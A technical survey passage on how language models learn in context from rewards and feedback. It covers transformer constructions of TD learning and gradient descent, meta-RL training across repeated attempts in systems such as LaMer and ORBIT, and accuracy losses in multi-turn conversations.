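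None of this involved rewards in the context window. The model appears to carry information about whether its current solution is going well, which could help it judge an attempt without a score. But in reinforcement learning, the TD error also changes the value estimates that guide later choices. Xu and colleagues' experiments don't show that success or failure on one attempt changes the next in this way.

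### Can a transformer run TD learning at all?

A transformer can run TD learning exactly, at least in a simplified form. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to estimate the value of a state from a record of states and rewards. Each state has a list of features φ, and the estimated value is the weighted sum w·φ. After a step from φ to φ′ with reward r, TD learning changes the weights by

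w ← w + α(r + γ w·φ′ − w·φ)φ.

They found settings for a transformer that make each layer equivalent to one such update, averaged over the steps in the context. With these settings, a 15-layer transformer performs 15 rounds of TD learning each time it reads its context. The layers carry forward only the effect that updating w would have on the estimated values. The network's trained weights, which do not include w, stay fixed.

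Training also produced these settings. It used many randomly generated tasks and adjusted the transformer only to make its value estimates more accurate, without specifying how to compute them. The weights repeatedly converged on the TD solution, although the same kind of network can implement other methods. A proof for a single layer partly explains this convergence, but it does not show that training must always lead to the TD solution.

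These results depend on conditions that language models don't meet. The transformer used linear attention, which omits softmax, the standard step that turns attention scores into positive shares adding up to 1. The input listed each state, the next state and the reward in a fixed layout. The task was to estimate values, not to choose actions. The outer loop itself used TD learning, while Wang, Blaser and colleagues point out that language models are usually trained differently. Their work proves that a transformer can carry out TD learning, which makes Demircan and colleagues' interpretation more plausible, but it doesn't show that Llama does the same calculation.

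Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, offer a looser account of transformers trained on the histories of reinforcement learning agents. They describe the network's changing activations as taking policy-gradient steps, but call this "a working interpretation rather than a formal equivalence". This interpretation led them to have the network predict its expected return and write the prediction into its context, which made its improvement somewhat steadier in two small maze tasks. The result suggests that an explicit value estimate helps such networks, but doesn't show how they adapt without one.

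### Learning by gradient descent without changing weights

A better-known claim is that in ordinary in-context learning, where the examples come with correct answers, a transformer learns from the examples by gradient descent. This method, which is used to train most neural networks, measures a model's errors and changes its weights slightly in the direction that reduces them.

The claim is easiest to see for a model with one weight, ŷ = wx. Suppose w starts at 0 and there are two examples, x = 1 with answer 2 and x = 2 with answer 4. One step of gradient descent on the squared error gives

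w = 0 + η × average of (y − 0)x = 0.4 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) / 2 = 2,

using a learning rate η of 0.4. For a new input of 3, the model predicts 2 × 3 = 6.

The same prediction can be computed without ever writing down w. Multiply each example's input by the new input, use the result to weight that example's answer, and average:

0.4 × (2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)) / 2 = 6.

Attention compares the current token with earlier tokens and adds up information from them, weighted by the comparison. In 2023, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues constructed weights with which one layer of linear attention performs exactly one step of gradient descent on a linear regression problem. When they trained such a layer on many regression problems, it learned an equivalent solution.

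This result is precise, but it covers a small class of networks. Each token held both an input and its answer, and the networks were trained only on regression problems. Deeper linear networks did better than ordinary gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a modified version of gradient descent, but it had an extra adjustable parameter, which makes the match weaker evidence. Networks with softmax, which real language models use, did not match gradient descent exactly.

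It's also unclear what gradient descent would mean for many language prompts. In the prompt that pairs "hello" with "bonjour", the examples show that the task is translation into French, but they don't contain the French for "goodbye", which the model must already know. In a regression problem, by contrast, the task is always the same and the examples supply everything the learner needs to find the slope.

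Damai Dai and colleagues argued that GPT models learn in context by gradient descent. A gradient step on a linear model can be written as linear attention, so they interpreted attention as a gradient step. The algebra is correct, but it applies to every linear attention layer, whatever the layer does. Describing attention as gradient descent therefore doesn't predict how a model will behave unless we also know which error the steps reduce.

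### Tests on a real language model

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish the claim that some weights would let a transformer learn in context by gradient descent from the claim that training on ordinary text produces such weights. They test the second claim mainly on LLaMA-7B.

In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the attention matrices would have to be zero for a model of LLaMA's size. The real matrices had far fewer values near zero. This counts against that exact construction but not every version of the calculation, because the matrices for the same operation can have few zeros if the network represents its inputs in different coordinates. Shen and colleagues also tracked GPT-J over part of its training. Its weights kept changing while its in-context learning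 stayed about the same, so the ability can't depend on one exact set of weights.

Shen and colleagues next compared how the order of the examples affects in-context learning and fine-tuning. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples averages their errors, so the order makes no difference. Language models process text from left to right, and rearranging the examples often changes their answers. The team put eight news-classification examples in ten different orders and found that the two methods differed in their sensitivity to order, even when fine-tuning used two common variants of gradient descent.

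In-context learning and fine-tuning also changed LLaMA's output probabilities in different ways. Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis. Their evidence is strong against in-context learning being the same as ordinary fine-tuning on the examples, but it can't rule out the much less specific claim that the network runs some gradient-like procedure on a smaller model inside it.

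### What is an implicit weight update?

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove an equivalence that does apply to ordinary transformers. In each transformer layer, attention gathers information from the context and passes the result to a small network that begins by multiplying it by a weight matrix W. Call the attention output a without the context and a′ with it. The context has the same effect as removing it and changing W by

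ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

For example, take the single numbers W = 2, a = 1 and a′ = 1.5. With the context, the result is 2 × 1.5 = 3. Without it, the formula adds 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1 = 1 to W, so the result is again 3 × 1 = 3. In a real model, ΔW is a rank-1 matrix, a very simple kind of change, and it is the smallest change to W that gives the same input to the rest of the small network. Dherin and colleagues extend the proof to stacks of layers with the extra connections that real transformers use, which require changing a vector as well as W.

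The model never makes this change, which is a different calculation that would give the same output. The equation holds for any prompt, including random words, and for a network with untrained weights, so the existence of such a change is not evidence that the model has learned anything useful.

ΔW also depends on the token the model is processing, whereas fine-tuning produces the same new weights for all later inputs. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to every position in the text, with a separate update for each.

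Dherin and colleagues also describe the updates as a form of gradient descent, in which each new token adds another change. They acknowledge that this follows from the algebra, because any series of additions to a matrix can be written as gradient steps on a suitably chosen loss. The description becomes informative when the loss matters for the task. For linear attention with specially chosen weights, they show that the updates amount to one step of gradient descent on the regression error. For networks with softmax, they rely on experiments with linear functions and report that the implicit updates closely followed ordinary fine-tuning.

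### From correct answers to rewards

In the gradient-descent results, every example includes the right answer, so the learner can measure its error as y − wx. A reward doesn't provide that answer or show how other attempts would have scored, so to learn from rewards, a learner also needs a way to choose what to try next.

The target in TD learning, r + γV(s′), includes the learner's own estimate of the next state's value. The standard update treats that estimate as a fixed correct answer, so TD learning is not gradient descent, as Wang, Blaser and colleagues point out. Evidence that a transformer performs gradient descent on regression problems therefore isn't evidence that it performs TD learning.

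The regression results are relevant to one part of a bandit problem, estimating each lever's average pay-out. This is a small regression problem, with the lever's past pay-outs as labelled examples. A transformer that can do regression in context could in principle keep such estimates. It would still have to use them to decide which lever to try next, and Gemma 2 usually failed at this step in Schmied and colleagues' experiment.

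## What changes when a model is trained across several attempts at each task?

Gemma 2 could often work out which lever to pull in a bandit problem but still pull another. When Schmied and colleagues trained the versions with 2 and 9 billion weights on these problems by reinforcement learning, the regret of both fell. One run of a bandit problem contains many pulls, so a model can use early results to choose later pulls. In many other tasks, the reward comes only at the end of an attempt, and ordinary reinforcement learning treats each attempt separately. Each attempt starts with an empty context window and is rewarded only for its own result, so a failed attempt that reveals something useful earns no more reward than any other failure.

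Training across attempts applies the method of the 2016 slot-machine networks to language models. The model tries the same task several times with a record of its earlier attempts in the context window, and the reward for a later attempt also counts towards the earlier ones.

### How a failed attempt earns credit

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, built a system of this kind called LaMer. The model gets up to three attempts at a task, and the series ends early if one succeeds. If gₙ is the reward that attempt n earns by itself, LaMer credits the attempt with

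Gₙ = gₙ + γgₙ₊₁ + γ²gₙ₊₂ + …

where γ, the discount on later attempts, is 0.6 by default. (LaMer also discounts rewards over the steps within an attempt, which the examples below leave out.) A success earns 10 and a failure earns 0. If the model fails twice and then succeeds, the credit is as follows.

| Attempt | Own reward | Credit when each attempt counts alone | Credit in LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|
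| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.36 × 10 = 3.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

This can make it worthwhile to gather information. Suppose a model can guess an answer that is right 30% of the time, and learns nothing from a wrong guess. Alternatively, it can spend its first attempt investigating, which never earns a reward, and then succeed 90% of the time on each later attempt. The expected returns are

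guess: 10 × (0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.36 × 0.7² × 0.3) = 4.8

investigate: 10 × (0 + 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 5.7.

If only the first attempt counted, guessing would score 3 and investigating 0. With three attempts, investigating scores higher as long as γ is above about 0.45. A higher discount factor therefore favors exploration, and the best value depends on the task. Jiang and colleagues got their best results in two environments with 0.6, but a value of about 0.9 helped in Minesweeper, where clicking on a mine ends the game but reveals the mine's location.

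Lin and colleagues use a simpler objective in their system, ORBIT. The model always plays three episodes, and its reward is the number of successes, with no discount. A solution it finds in the first episode can earn reward in all three, so ORBIT rewards a model for repeating a success as well as for finding one.

ORBIT turns this reward into changes in the weights by comparing four runs of the same task. If they contain 0, 1, 1 and 2 successes, the average is 1, so training makes every action in the run with two successes more likely, including those in its failed episode, and every action in the run with none less likely. This credit assignment is crude, because a pointless move in a good run gets as much credit as the move that revealed the answer. Over many runs, moves that reveal useful information should still get more credit than pointless ones, because they occur more often in good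 runs.

### Training on five games and testing on two others

Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle, a simplified blackjack, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with fixed hidden habits. They then tested the models on two games they had not trained on, Maze and Mastermind. In Maze, the player sees only the four neighbouring squares and has nine moves to reach the goal. In Mastermind, the player has three guesses at a code of three different digits between 1 and 6. The maze or code stayed the same for all three episodes. For comparison, they trained another model on the same training games with a reward for single episodes.

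The table shows how often the models with 8 billion weights succeeded in the third episode.

| Model | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 22% | 27% |
| Trained on single episodes | 45% | 21% |
| Trained across episodes (ORBIT) | 55% | 59% |

The two games support different conclusions. In Maze, single-episode training produced 23 of the 33 points that ORBIT gained, so most of the improvement came from getting better at such games rather than from learning across episodes. With 256 test mazes, the remaining 10-point gap is only a little over twice its standard error.

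Mastermind is much better evidence. There are 120 possible codes, and a player gets three guesses in the current episode but can also use the results of six guesses from earlier ones. The model trained on single episodes did slightly worse than the untrained one, though the difference could be chance, while ORBIT more than doubled the success rate. Blind guessing doesn't explain the improvement, since nine different guesses would include the code only 7.5% of the time.

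This ability may be less general than the results suggest. Mastermind was new to the model, but it resembles Wordle, which wasn't new. Both games involve guessing a hidden sequence from clues about which symbols are right and which are in the right place, so the model may have reused a strategy it already had. The model trained on single episodes had also never been trained with earlier episodes in its context, so the unfamiliar format may explain some of its weakness.

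Lin and colleagues also counted how many new states, such as squares in a maze, each model visited after it had failed.

| Model | New states in episode 2, after one failure | New states in episode 3, after two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 1.64 | 0.94 |
| Trained on single episodes | 4.11 | 1.27 |
| Trained across episodes (ORBIT) | 4.69 | 1.48 |

ORBIT explored the most, but single-episode training produced about 80% of the extra exploration in the second episode and 60% in the third. The comparison is slightly biased against ORBIT, because it failed less often and its remaining failures were probably on harder tasks. Even so, most of the extra exploration doesn't require a reward that spans several episodes.

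Larger models gained more from the training. When Lin and colleagues compared models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, success rose most with size in the third episode and least in the first, where the largest model sometimes did worse than a smaller one. We would expect this if larger models made better use of what they had found out in earlier episodes. These results are somewhat optimistic, however, because for each size the researchers reported the training checkpoint with the highest third-episode success on the test games.

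The largest ORBIT model has only 14 billion weights but roughly matched GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, which the researchers ran at a high reasoning setting. A general-purpose model can therefore adapt about as well in these games without ORBIT's training, although GPT-5.2's training may have included something similar.

### Three tries at the same puzzle

Jiang and colleagues matched the amount of practice more carefully. For each task, LaMer trained on eight series of up to three attempts, while ordinary reinforcement learning trained on 24 separate attempts. Both used Qwen3 with 4 billion weights. The table compares LaMer with GiGPO, the best of the ordinary methods and also the algorithm that updates LaMer's weights. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the model has to buy a product that fits a description.

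| Task | Ordinary training, 1 try | Ordinary, 3 tries | Ordinary, 3 tries with memory | LaMer, 1 try | LaMer, 3 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 44.1% | 47.9% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 60.4% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| WebShop | 73.4% | 75.2% | 74.0% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

After three tries, LaMer led the ordinary model by 11.8 points on Sokoban, 19.3 on Minesweeper and 13.9 on WebShop. (The paper's abstract swaps the last two figures.) Only LaMer had access to its earlier attempts. When Jiang and colleagues gave the ordinary model the same memory, the gaps became 8.0, 14.0 and 15.1 points. Memory accounts for about a third of the original gap on Sokoban and a quarter on Minesweeper, but none on WebShop.

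LaMer did worse than ordinary training on the first attempt at Minesweeper and WebShop, but better on later attempts. If the model had only become better at these tasks, it should have done better on the first attempt too. We would expect this pattern if LaMer gave up some reward on the first attempt to do better later, as Wang and colleagues' network did when it pulled the informative lever first.

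In Sokoban, by contrast, the whole board is visible, so exploration can't reveal anything new. A second attempt helps only because the model planned badly the first time. LaMer's gain there shows that it got better at correcting its plans.

More varied attempts could also explain all three gains, since variety can raise the chance of at least one success in three even if the model forgets every earlier attempt. The ordinary model barely benefited from extra tries. If each try at Sokoban had an independent 41.6% chance of success, at least one of three tries would succeed 80% of the time, but the actual figure was 44.1%. Ordinary training seems to have made the model repeat nearly the same attempt. Jiang and colleagues confirmed that it reduced the variety of the model's attempts and that LaMer preserved more of it. Running the LaMer model three times from an empty context would show how much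 of the gain comes from variety, but the paper reports no such test.

Results with a different base model suggest that gains can also come from better general skill. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, LaMer beat ordinary training on Sokoban by 14.0 points after three tries, but it already led by 11.7 points on the first try. On Minesweeper, its lead grew from 8.6 points on the first try to 23.4 after three. How much the model learns from its own failures therefore depends on both the model and the task.

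LaMer also outperformed ordinary training on tasks that differed from the training tasks. Both methods got worse with more boxes in Sokoban and more mines in Minesweeper, but at the hardest settings LaMer still led by about 10 points in Sokoban and 5 in Minesweeper. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the models were trained on four kinds of chore and tested on two others. Success rose from 58.1% with ordinary training to 81.0% with LaMer on chores that involve cooling an object, and from 36.0% to 50.2% on chores that involve moving two objects. These chores closely resemble the training chores, which included heating an object. LaMer's leads of 23 and 14 points were also similar to its leads on two of the training chores, 22 points on cleaning an object and 17 on examining one under a light. The results show that LaMer's advantage holds under a modest change of task, but not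 that it helps a model learn an unfamiliar kind of task from scratch.

Training takes about twice as long because the model must finish one attempt before starting the next, whereas separate attempts can run in parallel.

### Notes instead of the full record

After each failed attempt in LaMer, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next try. During training, the reflection receives the same reward as the next attempt, so the model learns to write notes that help that attempt succeed.

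Jiang and colleagues trained versions of LaMer that kept only the record of past attempts, only the reflections, or both. The table gives success within three tries.

| What stays in the context | Sokoban | Minesweeper | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past attempts | 34.8% | 69.5% | 89.3% |
| Reflections | 56.4% | 80.5% | 92.8% |
| Both | 55.9% | 74.4% | 89.1% |

Reflections alone worked best on every task. On Sokoban, the version with only past attempts did worse than ordinary training, which reached 44.1%, so a reward that spans several attempts isn't enough to guarantee an improvement. This fits Kwon and colleagues' finding that an untrained model tends to copy failed attempts in its context, but copies much less from a written summary. Training across attempts may not remove that tendency, and leaving the attempts out of the context avoids it.

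Several systems from 2026 also rely on notes. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) trains a model that looks up information over a series of attempts and writes a reflection after each one. One reason for this design is that a model can give the same wrong answer in many independent attempts, in which case more attempts don't help unless each one can build on the last.

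In *Meta-TTL* (2026), a second model reads the history after each attempt and writes new guidance, which becomes the acting model's entire system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of its context). Nothing else carries over to the next attempt. The outer loop optimises the instructions given to the second model, so it can improve the inner loop without changing the acting model's weights.

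Reflection training can also help a model that never uses reflections afterwards. *RubricEM* (2026), which trains models to do research, added it to a standard training method and found better average performance, even without extra context at test time. The paper suggests that reflections probably lead to better attempts during training, and that the model learns a better policy from those attempts. If so, the gain comes from improved weights and doesn't depend on an inner loop, so a higher score after reflection training isn't by itself evidence of learning in context.

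### Which attempts should earn the reward?

A comparison by Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, separates practice with earlier attempts in view from credit for later ones. Their own system rewards each attempt for its improvement on the attempt before:

Rₙ = gₙ − gₙ₋₁, with g₀ = 0.

Suppose a success is worth 10 and a failure 0. If the model succeeds, fails and succeeds, the rewards are 10, −10 and 10. If it fails twice and then succeeds, they are 0, 0 and 10. Both add up to 10, the value of the last attempt, because the values of the earlier attempts cancel out. Before discounting, the model therefore loses no reward by using its early attempts to explore. LaMer's return gives more credit to early success, which suits a user who wants the right answer on the first try.

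Keeping the series of attempts the same, Yang and colleagues also trained one version with LaMer's kind of return and another that rewarded each attempt alone. The second still improved from one attempt to the next, but ended lower than the version that rewarded improvement. Practice with earlier attempts in the context therefore seems to teach some adaptation by itself, and rewarding improvement strengthens it. LaMer's return came close on ALFWorld, at 89.8% against 91.4%, but produced almost no improvement on WebShop.

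The same study is the closest there is to an independent check on LaMer, and its results were mixed. The table shows final success rates, again for Qwen3 with 4 billion weights. Kuhn poker is a three-card version of poker.

| Task | Ordinary training (GiGPO) | LaMer | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 71.9% | 68.8% | 77.3% |
| WebShop | 79.7% | 70.3% | 100.0% |
| ALFWorld | 88.3% | 89.8% | 91.4% |
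| Tic-tac-toe | 41.4% | 60.2% | 67.2% |
| Kuhn poker | 65.6% | 59.4% | 65.6% |

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, LaMer did worse than ordinary training on three of the five tasks, including two on which Jiang and colleagues had reported large gains. Differences between the studies could explain this. Yang and colleagues let the model reason at length before acting, while Jiang and colleagues turned off extended reasoning. Yang and colleagues also allowed more attempts on some tasks, up to ten on ALFWorld, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. These differences could help the ordinarily trained model catch up. Yang and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, so they had less reason to find the best settings for LaMer. Still, other researchers can't yet count on reproducing LaMer's advantage.

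In tic-tac-toe, Yang and colleagues trained a model against several kinds of opponent without telling it which one it was playing. A model trained against a single opponent did slightly better against that opponent, but took longer to start drawing every game against a stronger opponent that neither model had trained against. More varied training in the outer loop seems to produce more general in-context learning in the inner loop. Similarly, Xie and colleagues' small networks learned in context only after training on a mixture of concepts.

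### Learning within a single attempt

A model can also learn to gather information within one long attempt. Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on ten kinds of task that require this, including twenty questions, murder mysteries, Battleship and customer service. Their method, PAPRIKA, works as follows:

1. Let the model attempt each task 20 times, with settings that make its attempts varied.
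2. Pair the best attempt, meaning a success in the fewest turns, with a randomly chosen worse one.
3. Train the model to imitate the best attempts.
4. Train it further to make the better attempt in each pair more likely than the worse one.

A question that narrows the possibilities brings no immediate reward, but it shortens the game, so it tends to appear in the preferred attempts. After training on about 22,500 attempts, the model's average success rate across the ten kinds of task had risen by 47% relative to its starting value. Its scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

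To test whether the skill carried over, Tajwar and colleagues left one kind of task out of training at a time. In the bandit task, the model had 20 pulls to find the best lever and then had to name it. Training on the other nine kinds of task raised its success rate from 42.25% to 62.25%. This is one of the clearer signs that practice at gathering information transfers, but the model was tested on only one bandit problem, which it played repeatedly. Badly formatted replies also counted as failures, so some of the gain may come from following the format more reliably. In Mastermind, training on the other tasks barely helped.

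### Training to reduce regret

Researchers can also select a model's attempts by regret. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) used regret to measure how well language models make repeated decisions, and found simple cases in which even GPT-4 did badly. In 2025, Chanwoo Park and colleagues turned the measure into a training method. According to Lin and colleagues, the method uses regret to select from a model's own runs, trains the model to imitate them, and repeats the process. Its main tests were on bandit problems.

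Selecting the examples a model imitates by regret instead of reward can keep it from copying poor choices that happened to win. If one lever pays out 70% of the time and another 40%, a player who pulls the worse lever ten times may win eight times, while a player who pulls the better one ten times may win only six. Selecting by regret, calculated from the average pay-outs, would choose the second player despite the lower reward. Calculating regret this way requires the true pay-out rates, which researchers usually know only in problems they have designed.

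*Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies regret to the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Ordinary training rewards only the final answer, so a model that wanders for thousands of tokens before finding it earns as much as one that makes steady progress. Suppose two models work on a problem in five stages, and we record the chance that each would be right if it had to answer after each stage:

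| Model | Stage 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Regret against always being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0 = 2.0 |
| Wandering | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0 = 3.2 |

Both models reach the right answer, so a reward for the outcome gives them the same score, but the steady model has less regret and would do better if it ran out of time. Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible way to reason about a problem, which nobody knows, so the method trains on a substitute that can be calculated without that knowledge.

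This treats a single answer as a series of attempts, with the model's own earlier reasoning as the history. Jiang and colleagues point out that the model works on mathematics without feedback from an environment. It may learn to use its time better, but it gets no outside signal about whether an earlier step worked.

### Do these models learn from the reward in their context?

In these experiments, the outer loop uses reward to update the model's weights. It is less clear whether the trained model then uses reward in its context, because neither Lin and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues report a reward intervention, and Kwon and colleagues' interventions didn't cover models trained for this purpose.

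In LaMer, the series ends at the first success, so every earlier attempt in the context is a failure with a reward of 0. Reward therefore can't help the model choose which earlier attempt to imitate. The model can learn from the fact that it failed, but anything more has to come from what it saw, such as the position of a mine, or from working out its own mistake. This is a useful form of learning from experience in context, but it is closer to diagnosing failures than to the bandit player's comparison of wins and losses.

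ORBIT's context can contain successes as well as failures, so reward could matter more. But in Mastermind and Maze, most of the information comes from the clues and the walls. A model that ignored being told it had succeeded could still work out the code from the clues, or reach the goal using its knowledge of the maze.

The experiments partly support the two-loop interpretation. They show that an outer loop spanning several attempts can make a small model better at adapting while its weights stay fixed, but they don't show that the inner loop learns from reward. ORBIT's result on Mastermind suggests that training on single attempts can leave this ability to adapt undeveloped.

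Besides running the trained models from an empty context, researchers could test the effect of reward directly by having the ORBIT model play bandit problems with true, random and flipped rewards. Bandits were not among its training games, and they have no clues or walls that the model could learn from instead.

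## Does a conversation work as a series of learning rounds?

ORBIT and LaMer trained models on games that restart after each attempt and keep the same goal. In an ordinary conversation, which is less orderly, the user asks for something, the model replies, the user responds, and the model tries again. The model's reply is a little like a pull on a slot machine, and the user's response is a little like the pay-out. We can therefore treat the conversation as the inner loop and all the training before it as the outer loop. The table shows how the parts correspond and where the fit is poor.

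| Meta-reinforcement learning | Conversation | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| The outer loop sets the weights | Pretraining and later training set the weights | Much of the later training rewards single replies, not whole conversations |
| One task | What the user wants | The user may change their mind or bring up something else |
| Action | The model's reply | One reply makes many choices at once |
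| Reward | The user's approval or disapproval | It comes mixed with facts and instructions, or not at all |
| New episode | The next reply | Nothing restarts, and the last draft and its mistakes stay in view |

Suppose a user asks for an invitation to a birthday dinner on Friday, and the model writes two paragraphs inviting people to the user's house. The user answers, "No, it's at Rosa's, and make it much shorter." The model then writes two lines that give the right place, and the user is happy.

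The reward contributed little to the improvement in the second draft. Only the word "No" expresses disapproval; "It's at Rosa's" is a fact and "make it much shorter" is an instruction. If the user had written "Lovely! It's at Rosa's, though, and make it much shorter," the model would presumably have produced the same two lines. A model that couldn't learn from reward at all could still make this correction by following what the user says.

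The conversation would be more like a bandit problem if the user had answered only "3 out of 10". The model would then probably need several more drafts to find out whether the place, the length or the tone was wrong. Few people give feedback this way, since telling the model what to change is quicker.

A changing goal causes a different difficulty, because the model can't simply favour recent information, as a learner can when a bandit's pay-out rates change. If the user decides to hold a lunch instead of a dinner, the model should discard the time but keep the restaurant. Some messages don't depend on the earlier conversation at all. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) examined real chatbot conversations and classified 36.4% of users' messages as largely self-contained. A series of such requests is more like separate tasks than repeated attempts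 at one task.

### The same information in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a user reveals a task gradually. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to get 60. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is 5 hours. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be until Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages supply the rate, the target and the melting. A model that answers before it learns about the melting will say 3 hours, and must abandon that answer when it does.

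The conversations worked as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini played the user. It could see every piece of the task and revealed at most one per message, choosing whichever fitted the conversation best.
2. The model being tested replied freely, without any warning that more information was coming.
3. If the reply contained a full answer, a program extracted and graded it.
4. The conversation ended when an answer was correct or the user had nothing left to reveal.

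Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 simulations with 15 models, about 600 instructions and six kinds of task. On average, the models performed 39% worse when the instruction was split across a conversation than when they received it all at once. The table gives GPT-4.1's scores out of 100.

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
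| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands to other programs | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Descriptions of tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all the models, combining the pieces in a single message preserved 95% of the original performance, so the splitting had lost little information. The grading also favoured the conversations, because a model could give several answers and get credit for the best one.

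The 39% figure compares two ways of giving a model the same information, so it doesn't show that answers get worse from round to round. In the snowball problem, a model's last answer is probably better than its first, which it gave before being told how fast Jay works. The simulated user also supplied facts and instructions instead of scores, so the experiment mainly tests how well a model revises its work when it gets new information.

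Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile) with its bad ones (the 10th). Scores in good runs fell by only 16% on average when the task came in pieces, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. With the randomness of its output at the lowest setting, GPT-4o's gap shrank to 2.8 points when it had the complete instruction, but stayed at around 30 in the split conversations. A small difference in an early reply can grow because it becomes part of the context for every later reply.

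Laban and colleagues found that models often filled in missing details with assumptions, gave a full answer too early, and then relied too heavily on that answer. We would expect this if a model treats its own guesses as evidence. Reasoning models did no better than the others. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

The 2026 version of *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, by Laban and colleagues, includes a variation with something close to a negative reward. After a failed conversation, the user told the model that its answers were wrong, listed all the information again, and asked for one more try. On four of the six tasks, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 59.1% to 76.6%, so the model corrected about 43% of its failures.

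A fresh start would have worked better, since GPT-4o succeeded 90.9% of the time when given the same list in an empty context. Even if it had also failed in conversation every task it failed with the list alone, fresh attempts would have corrected about 78% of the failed conversations. In the extra try, the model had all the information it needed, including that its earlier answers were wrong, so the most likely obstacle was the earlier conversation.

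### Are newer models better at this?

Newer models still lose accuracy in conversation, but less than older ones did. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (2026). On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%. Laban suspects that losses would be larger with real users who change their minds, which his simulated users didn't do.

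Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same split instructions in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* but graded only the final reply. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 13.7 points lower than with complete instructions and Grok 4.5 scored 16.4 lower, compared with drops of 19.3 for the older GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for the small Qwen3-14B. Grok scored highest with complete instructions, but Luna lost the least in conversation, so skill at a task is partly separate from the ability to keep track of it over several rounds.

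Other tests had similar results. *TurnWise* (2026) found that GPT-5 Chat did worse in conversations of several rounds than in its own single replies. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. That drop is harder to interpret because the judge couldn't see tool results from earlier requests, so it may have marked down answers that correctly reused them.

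### How much harm do the model's own replies do?

Li and colleagues tested this by replacing each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", leaving the user's messages unchanged, and having the model write its final reply again. The average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7, which recovered about a seventh of the 18.6-point average loss across the five models.

This small average combines large effects in both directions. Scores rose by 22.3 points on tasks in which the model issues commands to other programs, but fell by 13.3 on programming, where an earlier draft is often worth keeping. Among tasks with a right or wrong answer, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these changes may be random, since the same model can answer differently on a second run. The improvement didn't come from shortening the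 context, since in a smaller sample, filler as long as the original replies raised scores by 6.8 points, almost exactly as much as the single word did.

Li and colleagues also took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. This probably overstates how often a single reply caused the bad result, because each conversation had about six replies to try, and a bad result is likely to improve on some reruns anyway. When the researchers repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

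The model's replies therefore explain some of the loss, but models also have trouble combining facts spread across several messages. In Laban and colleagues' experiments, repeating all the earlier facts in every new message raised GPT-4o's score only from 59.1% to 65.3%.

Real conversations show similar effects. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for turning complex data into a simple map, and later wrote, "use t-SNE instead", which is another such method. The model carried over a setting that suited UMAP but caused a bug in t-SNE. When its previous reply was removed, it wrote correct code. The old answer was enough to cause the bug, even though the user's instruction was clear and nothing about the reward was misleading.

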